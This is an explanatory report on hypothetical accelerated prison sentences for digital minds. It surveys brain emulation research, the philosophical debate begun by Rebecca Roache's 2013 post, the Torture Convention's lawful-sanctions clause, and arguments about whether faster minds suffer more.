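# Accelerated prison sentences for digital minds and the lawful-sanctions exception to the torture ban

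## What are digital minds, and what does the torture ban say?

An accelerated prison sentence is a hypothetical punishment for a mind that runs on a computer. If the computer ran the mind fast, the mind would go through far more time in prison than passed on the clock. Philosophers have written about such punishments since 2013, and the best-known example is a sentence of 1,000 years. No state could impose one today, since no such prisoner exists. Lawyers still have a reason to think about it, because the UN Convention against Torture excludes suffering that comes only from "lawful sanctions" from its definition of torture. A legislature might hope to avoid the ban by making the accelerated sentence lawful.

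A digital mind is any mind that runs on a computer. An emulation is a digital mind made by copying the structure and workings of a particular person's brain, though laboratory work so far has attempted this only with animals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, by whatever means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might copy the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. The difference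 matters for criminal justice because a court that imprisoned the diary model might be punishing only an imitation of the offender.

### Where brain emulation stands

Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain. Emulating a brain requires recordings of living neurons, a map of how they connect (a connectome), and a computer model that combines the two. All of these are incomplete. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which researchers had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The closest were the larval zebrafish, at about 80% of the brain, and the worm *C. elegans*, at roughly half its neurons. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. The largest volume of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

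In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a full wiring diagram of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The diagram covers over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an animal's behaviour follows from such a map, using one of a female fly. They turned the map into a network of 172,433 very simple model neurons, kept the settings of an earlier fly-brain model without tuning them, and connected the network to a simulated body. One fixed rule turned smells and looming objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and another turned activity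 in the leg motor neurons into steps. The virtual fly found its way around walls to 95% of the 32 odour sources in nine arenas. It reached 18% when the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which but kept each neuron's number and type of connections, and 2% when they replayed the intact fly's leg commands with the senses switched off.

The wiring explains much of how the fly's brain works, but not all of it. Of 15 pathways whose role in the living fly is known, only seven passed the researchers' tests outright. The neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump, for instance, could not drive its target until they added a connection by hand to represent an electrical link missing from the map. The network's response to smells was also far too dense, and they had to cut one class of synapse to 0.15 of its original strength to bring the response near the range measured in real flies.

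The company Eon Systems has claimed more. It says it has joined a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body and plans a mouse emulation within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. *Un experimento revolucionario*, a Spanish-language article in the newspaper Cuarto Poder, lists some of the limits. The original scan covered only the brain, so the team could not trace the real motor neurons and relied on movement patterns from the body model. The connections between neurons also never change, so the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories. A human emulation with that defect could not remember the previous year of its imprisonment.

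By September 2026 hobbyists were posting videos of fly connectomes "playing" computer games, and one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault (2026) replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The first claim is easy to support, because a connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. No measurement can yet settle the second claim.

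In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. The model is the size of a human brain, but it is not a copy of one and contains nobody's memories. The team used MRI scans to set the number of neurons in each small block of tissue, then generated the individual connections at random, in proportions taken from scans of the brain's larger fibre tracts. The neurons are simple and the synapses never change.

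*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the full report, suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, one of the report's co-authors expects the first human brain on a computer in the next few decades rather than the next few years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. These forecasts are hardly independent, because an Allen Institute scientist worked on the same report.

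### Clock time and subjective time

Clock time is time as people measure it in the outside world. Subjective time is the amount of time a mind lives through, measured by its own mental processing. The speed-up factor is the second divided by the first, which gives

subjective time = clock time × speed-up factor

At a factor of 1,000, one hour on the clock contains 1,000 subjective hours, or nearly six weeks. A prison term of ten subjective years would be over in less than four days. At a factor of 1, subjective time matches clock time, and below 1 it passes more slowly, so at 0.5 the same term would take twenty years on the clock.

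An accelerated sentence is a prison term that a digital mind serves at a speed factor above 1. Emulated incarceration is the wider term for confining a digital mind in a simulated prison at any speed. Both differ from a change in felt duration, which is how long a period seems to the person in it. For example, a dull afternoon can feel long to someone whose brain is running at its usual rate.

For a human emulation, a speed-up factor of 1, meaning it runs as fast as a brain, would already be an achievement. Higher factors haven't been shown to be impossible, but those in the thousands or millions belong to the thought experiment. Michael Andregg of Eon argues, in Cuarto Poder's account, that digital minds could run much faster than brains because transistors work billions of times faster than neurons. That comparison leaves out the time a brain model needs to fetch an enormous number of connections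 from memory and pass signals between processors. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips, not raw processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks at mammalian scale. They write that running a mammal-sized model in real time strains current machines even with simplified neurons. For the human-sized model, Feng and colleagues report about 2,900 seconds of computation for the core of their run but not how much brain time it covered, so nobody can work out a speed-up factor from their figure.

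### What punishment is for

Philosophers and criminal lawyers usually discuss four reasons for punishing people:

- Retributivism is the view that offenders should be punished because, and only as much as, they deserve it.
- Deterrence is the use of punishment, or the threat of it, to discourage the offender and others from committing crimes.
- Incapacitation means making further crimes impossible or difficult, usually by keeping the offender away from potential victims.
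- Rehabilitation aims to change offenders so that they can live in society without offending again.

A state that introduced an accelerated sentence would presumably defend it on one or more of these grounds. But a good reason for punishing someone is not in itself a defence to a charge of torture, and the Convention explicitly lists punishment among the purposes of torture.

### The definition of torture

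The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Torture in 1984, and 165 states had joined it by November 2018, according to the campaign group End Corporal Punishment's *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment*. Article 1(1) defines torture by four elements, all of which must be present.

1. There is "severe pain or suffering, whether physical or mental". Mental suffering is enough by itself, so the lack of a body would not put a digital prisoner outside the definition.
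2. Someone inflicts it intentionally. An accident or simple carelessness does not count.
3. There is a purpose behind it. The Article lists obtaining information or a confession, punishing the victim for something that the victim or a third person did or is suspected of having done, and intimidation or coercion. It adds any reason based on discrimination.
4. A public official, or someone else acting in an official capacity, inflicts the suffering, instigates it, consents to it or acquiesces in it.

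For a court-imposed sentence, the third and fourth elements would be easy to show, because the state is acting and its purpose is to punish. The dispute would be about severity, and perhaps also about intent if the state replied that it meant only to confine the prisoner. Severity is hard to define even for human victims. Participants at a 2001 expert seminar, whose proceedings appear in the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *The Definition of Torture* (2001), agreed that objective criteria for severity are difficult to establish, and one proposal was that its level varies with the victim's point of view. They generally thought purpose was a more objective test, because it focuses on the context and the perpetrator.

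The lawful-sanctions clause, the last sentence of Article 1(1), excludes pain or suffering "arising only from, inherent in or incidental to lawful sanctions" from the definition of torture. This is puzzling because the definition has just named punishment as one of the purposes that can make inflicting pain torture. If "lawful" means lawful under national law, a parliament could exclude almost any cruelty by writing it into the criminal code, and the ban would fail to constrain the state, which is best placed to inflict pain as punishment. If it means lawful under international law, the clause is much safer, but it is harder to see what it adds. The experts at the 2001 seminar raised this question, though they agreed that states cannot simply decide for themselves what counts as a lawful sanction.

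### The other bans

A state that won the argument about Article 1 would still be bound by Article 16, which obliges states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment that falls short of torture. Lawyers call this ill-treatment. Article 16 has no lawful-sanctions clause, but its duties are lighter. Article 4 requires every member state to make torture a crime, with penalties that reflect its gravity, and Article 16 contains no matching requirement for ill-treatment. Classifying an act as torture also matters for reasons outside the treaty's text. According to the Association for the Prevention of Torture, torture carries a special stigma and can open the way to universal jurisdiction, under which a state may prosecute a crime committed abroad by foreigners.

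Article 7 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a general human rights treaty from 1966, bans torture and ill-treatment and has no lawful-sanctions clause. The second paragraph of Article 1 of the Torture Convention allows for broader rules elsewhere, so the lawful-sanctions exclusion in the first paragraph cannot by itself narrow the Covenant.

International law also treats the ban on torture as a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), meaning that no treaty or national law can set it aside. It binds even states that never joined the Convention. Article 2 of the Convention similarly rules out war, political instability, any other emergency, or an order from a superior as a justification for torture. But applying the peremptory ban still requires a definition of torture, so the lawful-sanctions clause remains relevant.

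### Would the prisoner be a person?

Article 1 covers suffering inflicted on "a person". The rest of this report assumes that the digital mind is conscious and can suffer, and that it is legally a person. People dispute both assumptions.

Some philosophers think consciousness depends on how a system is organised, so the right program could be conscious on any suitable hardware. Others think it depends on living tissue, in which case even a perfect emulation would not be conscious, and there would be nobody to punish. Research on emulation has not settled which view is right, and Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness out of their report.

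Legal personhood is separate from the capacity to feel. Companies are legal persons even though they feel nothing, and the law in most places treats animals as property, including the many that can suffer. No human emulation has ever existed, so no court has had to decide whether one would be a legal person. Because the states that drafted the Convention were writing about human beings, any legal conclusion about a digital prisoner has to extend existing rules to a case their drafters did not foresee. If the mind were conscious but not a legal person, the current Convention would probably not protect it, and the case against the sentence would have to rest on ethics or new legislation.

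## What punishments have philosophers described?

The 1,000-year sentence began as a response to a real murder. Daniel Pelka, a four-year-old boy in Coventry, died in March 2012 after his mother and stepfather starved him, beat him and held him under water until he passed out. In August 2013 a court sentenced them both to life with a minimum of thirty years. That same day the philosopher Rebecca Roache called the punishment "almost laughably inadequate" in *Enhanced punishment*, a post for the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, and asked how technology could make it more severe.

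Roache opposed bringing back the death penalty and took it for granted that retribution was appropriate in this case. She found thirty years in prison inadequate, but she wrongly thought it was the harshest sentence available in the UK and that the couple would go free at the end of it. Readers replied that thirty years was only the earliest point at which the couple could get parole, and that a court can impose a harsher sentence, a whole life order, which rules parole out. Roache accepted that her account was not quite correct.

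### Four ways to make a sentence worse

Roache described four techniques: life extension, altered perception of duration, robot prison officers and mind uploading. Only the last involves a digital mind.

Life extension would lengthen the sentence by keeping the prisoner alive longer. Roache cited Aubrey de Grey, the co-founder of an anti-ageing research foundation, who believes that the first person to live to 1,000 has already been born. At the rate of just over £30,000 a year reported in The Next Web's *Life-extending tech will force us to rethink punishment* (2018), a 1,000-year prison term would cost more than £30 million. Roache suggested that a society could absorb this cost if its citizens also worked for longer.

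Life extension might also unintentionally lengthen the time prisoners serve. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, pointed out in a comment under the post that some prisoners are serving fixed terms so long that nobody expects them to reach the end, and a prisoner who stopped ageing would have to serve the whole term. A state could hardly avoid this by withholding the treatment. Roache argued in a later interview, quoted in HuffPost UK's *In The Future Prisoners Could Be Made To Literally Serve 1,000 Year Sentences*, that if everyone else had a right to the treatment, refusing it to prisoners would mean denying them medical care. A commentator in Practical Ethics' *Lifespan Enhancement and Punishment* was less sure, because people who break the law arguably forfeit various rights and this might be one of them.

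Altering a prisoner's perception of time would change only how long the sentence feels. Roache listed some things that seem to make time pass more slowly, including fear, psychoactive drugs, mindfulness meditation and a lower body temperature. In 2013 she suggested that the worst offenders could go to special prisons designed to make time drag as much as possible. She gave no figure for the size of any of these effects. To make a ten-year sentence feel like 1,000 years, a prison would have to make time feel a hundred times longer.

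Robot prison officers would remove a limit on how unpleasant a prison can be. Human staff deal with prisoners every day and are safer if the prisoners are reasonably content, but robots would not need that protection. This is probably the most weakly reasoned of the four ideas because, as one reader objected, prisons with human staff have been very cruel, both in the past and today.

### A thousand years in under nine hours

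Under the uploading proposal, the state would scan the offender's brain, run the resulting emulation a million times faster than a brain, and keep it in a simulated prison for 1,000 subjective years. An average year has 8,766 hours, so the sums are

1,000 years × 8,766 hours per year ≈ 8.77 million hours

8.77 million hours ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 8.77 hours

At a factor of one million, a thousand years would pass in about eight hours and 46 minutes. Roache's figure was eight and a half hours, which she took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He used it in an unpublished 2010 manuscript to illustrate "speed superintelligence", meaning a mind like a human one but much faster. Bostrom was describing a thousand years of thinking, so the rounding was harmless, but it would matter in a prison sentence. The missing 16 minutes contain about thirty subjective years, which is the minimum term of Daniel Pelka's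 killers.

Roache pointed out that an accelerated sentence would cost taxpayers far less than keeping somebody alive for a millennium. She added that a few hours of treatment and rehabilitation, each equal to 114 subjective years, could follow on the same day. By that evening the offender could return to a biological body, if that became possible, or go into exile in a simulated world.

Roache later saw a problem with the rehabilitation, which sounds like the kinder part of the plan. In *More cyborg justice*, an April 2014 interview with a blogger named André, she wondered whether centuries in prison might reform people whom nobody can currently reform, such as an eighty-year-old psychopathic serial killer. She then asked whether it would be fair to hold someone for hundreds of years on the off-chance that it worked. The same question applies to the upload, and it would be easy to keep trying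 because so little time would pass outside.

She described the simulated prison only as "hard labour" and did not specify whether the prisoner would have company, visits, sleep or any way to appeal. These omissions are understandable in a blog post, but they make the proposal difficult to judge, because 1,000 years alone in a cell and 1,000 years in a simulated village are very different punishments. Human supervision would also be a problem at this speed. If a human officer took one minute to respond to a call for help, the prisoner would wait almost two years.

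In 2013 Roache did not expect anyone to carry out the sentence. A court would need to know that scanning and simulating a brain moves the person onto the computer, rather than killing the offender or merely producing a copy. She had "serious doubts" that philosophers would ever settle this well enough for uploading to be practicable as a punishment. These doubts concerned whether the simulated prisoner would be the offender, and they left open whether anyone should be punished this way.

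### The "humanity gap"

Readers objected to the post almost at once, and the two most useful objections came from Owen Schaefer and David Wallace.

Schaefer argued that the techniques would either fail as punishments or amount to torture. Life extension might fail because most prisoners seem to prefer life in prison to death. Those facing execution fight hard for a life sentence instead, and most people serving life are not constantly attempting suicide. Extra centuries in prison could therefore be a benefit. Uploading and altered perception avoid this problem, since the state could make the added years as unpleasant as it liked. But the state would then be deliberately causing severe mental distress, which Schaefer saw as psychological torture. Anyone willing to accept torture could use isolation and beatings, which are available now and much cheaper.

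His argument relies on an assumption, which he flagged as his own opinion, that the added years harm prisoners only if those years are not worth living. This looks wrong for ordinary imprisonment, because a year in a cell replaces a year of freedom. It is more plausible for the accelerated sentence. An offender who served 1,000 subjective years in a day would lose only that day of life outside, and the prison years would be added to their life. If those years were tolerable, the offender might even be better off, at least on this way of counting. To be sure of punishing anyone, the state would have to make the years bad. One possible reply is that most people would surely refuse a thousand extra years of tolerable imprisonment, but the objection still seriously challenges the idea that speed alone could make a sentence harsher while its conditions stayed humane.

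Roache largely conceded the point about torture. She replied that the border between severe punishment and torture needed an examination she had not carried out, and she edited the end of her post to acknowledge that people can dispute what counts as humane. As a comparison, she cited Nutraloaf, a food designed to be as boring as possible without being painful. American prisons give it to some misbehaving prisoners, and prisoners have challenged it in court. She rejected making anyone's life in prison so bad that it was not worth living, because a legal system should not sink to the level of child abusers. But she also thought that, if society wants fitting retribution for people like Daniel's parents, living in prison should not be much better for them than death. Together, these conditions would require the prisoner's life to be barely worth living.

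Wallace argued more generally that if the problem with a thirty-year sentence is that the killers suffer less than their victim did, the state does not need new technology to fix it. Whips, racks, shackles and starvation diets already cause suffering reliably. Britain refuses to use them because people there believe that the state should not inflict such suffering on anyone, whatever that person has done. The country has therefore already given up on matching the suffering of the crime. The new techniques are unnecessary whether or not one agrees with that refusal, since anyone who disagrees can return to the old methods.

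In her reply, Roache denied that she wanted an eye for an eye. She explained that she had assumed the harshest current sentence could become more unpleasant without immediately becoming inhumane, and she called this margin the "humanity gap". She said she would not advocate any of her techniques that turned out to be inhumane, but she did advocate having the debate.

This is a fair but incomplete answer to Wallace. A punishment could in principle be worse than thirty years in a British prison and still be much milder than the rack, and whole life orders are arguably an example. But Roache assumed that there is a range between the two and gave no argument that an accelerated sentence would fall within it. A term more than thirty times as long as the minimum in the Pelka case might well be too severe to fall within that range.

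### The interview and the headlines

The magazine Aeon took an interest in the post, which might otherwise have stayed obscure. In January 2014 its writer Ross Andersen interviewed Roache, Sandberg and their colleague Hannah Maslen, who were planning an academic paper on punishment and technology. Aeon published the interview that March.

Roache was more speculative in the interview than in the post. Gizmodo Australia's authorised excerpt quotes her on the time-slowing pill that became the most famous part of the story. Psychoactive drugs already distort people's sense of time, she reasoned, so "you could imagine" one that made a prisoner feel that 1,000 years had passed. She hadn't found any prison that used such a technique. The nearest examples she knew of were interrogators who use constant or unusual light to disorient people, and a Spanish Civil War prison that used modern art to make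 the surroundings unpleasant.

In the interview passages reprinted in Gawker's *In the Future, Jail Will Be Eternal Life in an "Artificial Hell"*, Andersen asks Roache whether any crime could justify an eternal sentence and suggests Hitler as a test case. Roache answers that proportionality makes it hard to think of one, since even a life term for every person killed in the Second World War would eventually end. The only candidate she can offer is a deliberate attempt to destroy the planet and all future generations. She also mentions the view that a body living for 1,000 years would hold a succession of different people, in which case a prisoner aged 940 might be punished for a crime that someone else committed at 40.

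The coverage left out much of this. The Daily Mail's article, reprinted as Sunday Times (Sri Lanka)'s *Could we condemn criminals to suffer for hundreds of years*, opens with 1,000 years in an "artificial hell" and attributes the claim to "scientists at Oxford University". The phrase came from Aeon's introduction to the interview. Roache was a philosopher and had no laboratory or team. The Mail also turned her "you could imagine" into a claim that society might not be far from developing the pill. BioEdge had already covered her 2013 post under the headline *Death's too good for these crims, says Oxford bioethicist*, which hardly reflected what she had written. Some outlets repeated the errors despite corrections. More than four years later, CathNews' *Biotechnology could let us extend convicts' lives indefinitely* (2018) still credited the idea to a team of Oxford scientists.

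Some commentators used the story to discuss existing prisons. Pacific Standard's *Radical Life Extension and Time-Slowing Drugs* called the uploading idea "bonkers" and turned to the 160,000 people then serving life sentences in the United States, 50,000 of them without the possibility of parole. A Gizmodo article argued that if American courts gave harsher sentences to people of colour, they would do the same with sentences lasting centuries.

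Ari Schulman made a more serious complaint in The New Atlantis, that Roache had written advocacy and called it analysis. He said she had explained at length why a state might want these punishments, offered only practical reasons against them, and retreated to academic neutrality when people were shocked. Roache answered that considering the ethics of an idea is different from endorsing it, and that in 2008 she had published a paper arguing that we should assess the ethics of technologies before they arrive.

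The texts support each of them in part. Schulman was right that the original post contains no ethical objection, beyond conceding that people can dispute what is humane. Roache had even called the techniques "my proposals" in her reply to Schaefer. She later admitted that she had written the post more emotionally than usual, and said that she would have explained the difference between raising an idea and endorsing it if she had expected so many readers. But Schulman had less evidence about Roache's intentions. Roache also expressed doubts about uploading in the post, and she had already refused in the comments to defend any technique that turned out to be inhumane.

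Roache published a formal clarification, *The future of punishment*, in March 2014. She wrote that she did not endorse any of the methods in the interview or the media coverage, and described the work as "an exercise in philosophy". She was interested in the more general questions of whether prison sentences should get longer as people live longer, just as fines have risen with wealth, and whether a state should use technology, if it could, to give everyone who received a punishment a similar experience. She also worried about unintended effects. For example, if people had phone implants, cutting a prisoner off from the outside world could require surgery without consent.

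When some critics claimed that only an evil person could think up such punishments, Roache replied that science fiction writers had already done so. In one *Star Trek* episode, as she describes it, the authorities speed up prisoners' minds so that they serve a long virtual sentence in minutes or hours. In Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, people freeze criminals in time to postpone their punishment. Pickens, in *Time Dilation Drug Could Let Heinous Criminals Serve 1,000 Year Sentences*, compared the pill to the film *Inception*. A reader of The New Atlantis cited Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* and the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas", which comes closest to Roache's upload. At the end of the episode, a police officer leaves a digital copy of a murderer running over Christmas at 1,000 years a minute, a speed-up factor of about 526 million. The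 officer does this on a whim, without a court order.

### Inhumane, or only unfamiliar?

In *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Luke Davies argued that even a strict retributivist should reject the techniques. He wrote that thirty years without liberty is already a severe punishment, worse than people outside prison can imagine. A term more than ten times the length of a normal life would be "grossly inhumane", and he expected that many prisoners would no longer find their lives worth living. He also worried that the pill could leave people confined to their own thoughts. An uploaded prisoner would have no body for hard labour to injure, but he thought the psychological damage would be real and severe enough to justify a ban.

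Davies admitted that he had no principle for telling harsh but fair punishment from torture. Sandberg pressed him on this in the comments, arguing that whether a very long sentence makes life not worth living is mostly an empirical question, and that people tend to adapt to bad circumstances better than others expect. Davies agreed that he would change his mind if the evidence supported Sandberg's view. He also conceded that his judgement depended on social facts, and that the same sentence could be permissible if people normally lived many times longer than they do now.

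That concession makes his argument harder to use against accelerated sentences in particular. In a society where digital minds routinely lived for tens of thousands of subjective years, 1,000 years in prison would be a modest part of a life. That could not be true of the first human emulation, who would have a human past and human expectations. His argument is therefore strongest when applied to the first emulation.

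Sandberg wrote that the media had made Roache look like a "ruthless retributionist", which he considered unfair to her and her co-authors. He explained that their draft paper "toys a bit" with deliberately making prison worse, but that this "seems hard to justify". He found rehabilitation and incapacitation far more plausible reasons to punish, and saw no way that extra suffering would help with either.

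Roache gave the fullest account of her position in the April interview with André, who had reviewed her ideas with open sarcasm. She explained that her original post had been trying to work out a problem about proportionate punishment. Suppose a person had to choose between Daniel Pelka's fate, months of torture followed by death, and his killers' sentence, thirty years of mild deprivation. She guessed that nobody would choose Daniel's fate. If the two were equally bad, people should find the choice difficult and perhaps split about evenly. She concluded that the killers' punishment is not proportionate to the crime, and that the law can't make it so while it rules out inhumane treatment. Roache thought a pure retributivist would therefore be committed to endorsing any technology that adds severity without inhumanity. She defended a role for desert in punishment, but she was not a pure retributivist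 and did not endorse such technology.

By then she had come to doubt that the gap was as easy to find as she had assumed. It isn't obvious how a new technique changes the severity of a punishment, or where humane punishment ends. She suspected that much of what people mean by "humane" is "familiar", and noted that a common definition of inhumane punishment includes the word "unusual". An inhumane punishment can become familiar over the years without getting any kinder. Her main example was prison. She found it "quite horrifying" that the current system can lock people up when they are very young and never let them out alive.

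This is a good reason to examine existing prisons more closely, but it does little to justify accelerated sentences. Even if strangeness doesn't prove that a punishment is inhumane, critics can still point to the length of the sentence and the suffering it would presumably cause. Someone who had grown up with accelerated sentences could object to them on the same grounds.

As her own alternative, Roache imagined a drug that would make offenders feel intense empathy for the victim and remorse for the crime. Unlike an accelerated sentence, which would shorten punishment only for outside observers, the drug would shorten it for the offender too. The experience would be morally appropriate, and unpleasant enough for a retributivist to accept it in place of a prison term. Offenders might choose between the drug and a long sentence, and victims or their relatives might have some say. Roache offered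 this as a "first shot" and was not certain that it would be more humane than prison. She had already asked in March whether remorse from a drug is as good as remorse that arises spontaneously, and the proposal has other problems too. Still, it is the closest she came to recommending a technology.

### The unfinished paper

Roache, Sandberg and Maslen planned a paper called "Cyborg justice: punishment in the age of transformative technology". They presented some of the material at a work-in-progress meeting in Oxford, but the paper does not seem to have appeared under that title. Roache did publish a chapter, *Enhanced Punishment* (2016), in *Philosophers Take On the World*, an Oxford University Press collection of short pieces based on the Practical Ethics blog. The joint paper was still unfinished when a journalist visited her for The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform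 how we think about punishment*. "Really it's a book," she said. The Next Web republished the article in May 2018, so the conversation may have taken place somewhat earlier.

She was by then more worried about prisons getting harsher by default than about anyone building an artificial hell. As more of life moves online, for instance, a prisoner without internet access loses more than one did twenty years ago, even if no legislator decided to increase the punishment. She had also become more convinced that people cannot do without the idea of desert. She seems to have taken the project no further. According to her IAI speaker profile, *Rebecca Roache*, her 2023 book is about swearing and her next one is about speaking in code.

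## Would the offender really serve a longer sentence?

Roache assumed that an emulation running a million times faster than a brain would serve 1,000 years in under nine hours. That could be wrong if the emulation didn't experience the sentence as 1,000 years, or if its mind wasn't the offender's.

### A fast mind and a slow afternoon

A faster mind is different from one for which time merely drags. In a 2020 report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft separates the two by asking whether the number of experiences has changed. On a boring day, other people don't seem to move in slow motion, and a favourite song doesn't sound slower. Boredom therefore probably adds nothing to the amount of experience in a day, however long the day seems.

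In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Andreas Mogensen (2025) distinguishes felt duration from judged duration, which is only a belief about how much time has passed. Someone who was in pain for six minutes but believes it was five still had six minutes of pain. By the same reasoning, a prison could not lengthen a sentence by making the prisoner lose track of time.

Time could seem to pass normally for an accelerated prisoner. If the cell, the meals and the daylight ran at the prisoner's own speed, a simulated day would seem like an ordinary day, and 1,000 years would contain about 365,000 of them. Roache's time-slowing pill would instead make each day feel longer without adding any days. Research on how fear and drugs affect the sense of time is therefore relevant to the pill but barely relevant to the upload.

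### What fear and drugs do to time

People who survive accidents often report that everything slowed down. In *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?*, Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) tested this by dropping volunteers 31 metres into a net. Each volunteer wore a wrist display that alternated between a number and its negative image. People can read the number if the alternation is slow, but above a certain speed the images blend into a blank. The researchers found each person's limit on the ground, then set the display slightly too fast to read. If fear sped up vision, the volunteers should have been able to read the number as they fell.

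The volunteers read the digits no better while falling than other people did on the ground, yet the fall seemed long to them afterwards. Seven volunteers used a stopwatch to time an imagined fall before they jumped, and then to time their own fall from memory. The average rose 36%, from 2.17 to 2.96 seconds. The real fall took 2.49 seconds, so they overestimated their own by only about 19%. If their vision had sped up by 36%, they should have read about 79% of the digits correctly. Stetson and colleagues suspect that a frightening event leaves a richer memory, which people later mistake for a longer event.

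The display tested eyesight, not the speed of thought. Mogensen points out that some philosophers explain the slow-motion reports by faster thinking. In a 1977 study of life-threatening accidents, most people said their thoughts had sped up.

Other experiments on fear give mixed results. In *Distortions to Passage of Time Judgements (POTJ) due to virtual threat*, a study of 37 people, those whose skin conductance (a sign of arousal) rose most felt time pass more slowly, but they did not give longer estimates of how much time had passed. This suggests that felt and judged duration are separate. *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* reports the results stated in its title, at least for short intervals, although the effect of fear came close to significance in the opposite direction to that of anxiety.

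The evidence on drugs is also mixed. Cannabis users reliably report that time slows, according to *Cannabis, lived time, and the disruption of temporal self-experience* (Ricci, De Berardis and colleagues, 2026). In *The effects of microdose LSD on time perception* (Yanakieva, Polychroni and colleagues, 2018), 48 healthy people aged 55 to 75 took either water or a dose of LSD so small that they barely noticed it. They watched a blue circle appear on a screen for between 0.8 and 4 seconds, then tried to hold down a key for the same length of time. For intervals of two seconds or more, the people on LSD held the key down longer than the people on water. An earlier trial of psilocybin at a full dose found the opposite. In a 1959 LSD experiment with intervals of 15 minutes to four hours, the closest of these to a prison day, people underestimated how much time had passed. Granisetron, which blocks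 one type of serotonin receptor, made no significant difference when 12 men tried to mark out a minute, according to *The Role of the Serotonergic System in Time Perception*.

None of this comes close to making a ten-year sentence feel like 1,000 years, which would require time to seem 100 times as long. For the volunteers in free fall, time seemed 1.36 times as long, for under three seconds, and probably only in memory.

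### Does running faster make suffering longer?

Philosophers disagree about whether clock time or subjective time measures the harm of a bad experience.

Schukraft's Rethink Priorities report supports counting subjective moments, because if one animal has more moments of experience per second than another, a painful second contains more pain for it. He estimates that songbirds and honeybees have between two and ten times as many moments per second as humans, and puts the chance of morally relevant differences between species at about 70%. He also compares duration to intensity. The same electric shock can hurt one person more than another, and morally we care about how bad it feels, not about the voltage. He thinks we should likewise care about how long pain feels rather than how long it lasts by the clock.

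Mogensen replies in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of his paper. He argues that when somebody touches a hot stove, the duration of the burning sensation, which a clock can measure, matters in itself, rather than how long the hand stayed on the stove. He puts the chance of morally relevant differences at 10–30%, but says his view is not very stable.

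Mogensen asks what felt duration could consist of. One theory is that events feel long when our thoughts run fast relative to them. He finds this plausible, but sees no reason why the relative speed of someone's thoughts should in itself make a pain worse. Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer when it contains more frames. Mogensen can explain why extra frames would make pain much worse only if tiny gaps of unconsciousness separate them. A faster mind would then have shorter gaps, so pain would fill more of each second.

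This explanation puts a limit on the effect. If a frame lasts *x* milliseconds and the gap after it lasts *y*, then closing the gaps completely multiplies the pain by

(x + y) ÷ x = 1 + y/x

If frames and gaps were equally long, a speed-up could at most double the pain. The accelerated prisoner's nine hours would then be at most as bad as 18 ordinary hours of the same treatment. For the pain to be a million times worse, ordinary people would have to be conscious for only a millionth of their waking lives.

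Many people find a thought experiment more persuasive than any of this. Suppose tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. Engineers then use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times. One run takes decades and another takes less than an hour. Each run performs the same computations and, if simulations can be conscious, produces the same experiences. None of the simulated Simones could tell how fast she was running. Their lives therefore seem to contain equal amounts of suffering, which would make clock time irrelevant.

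Mogensen argues that two experiences can differ in how bad they are even if nobody could tell them apart from the inside. He compares a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second with the same mind feeling the same pain for two seconds. The function *f*(*t*) = 2*t* pairs every moment of the shorter pain with a moment of the longer one. The mind could not tell the paired moments apart, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

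This is a good objection to relying on what Simone could notice, but a weaker one to the view that the amount of processing matters. A mind running at a constant speed does twice as much processing in two seconds as in one, so anyone who holds that view can agree that the longer pain is worse. But the Simones all do the same amount of processing. Mogensen separately answers that standard models of computation list the steps but leave out how long they take, while real experience happens in time. That may show that the models are incomplete, but not that a slower run contains more suffering.

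A reader of *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* pointed out that turning down a processor's clock speed lengthens the wait between signals without slowing the signals themselves. If Simone feels nothing during the waits, the slow run is no worse for her than the fast one. This argument applies only to speed changes that add or remove waiting. A new chip with faster signals would also shorten the active time between waits.

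Mogensen measures how long a pain lasts by the clock. Suppose a prison ran an emulation at half speed without changing any of its thoughts. The prisoner would notice no difference, but each pain would last twice as long by the clock, so on Mogensen's view it would be twice as bad. A state that wanted its prisoners to suffer more would then slow them down, and accelerating a sentence would make it more lenient. Some people will accept that, but it is at least as hard to believe as any of the problems Mogensen finds with measuring by felt duration.

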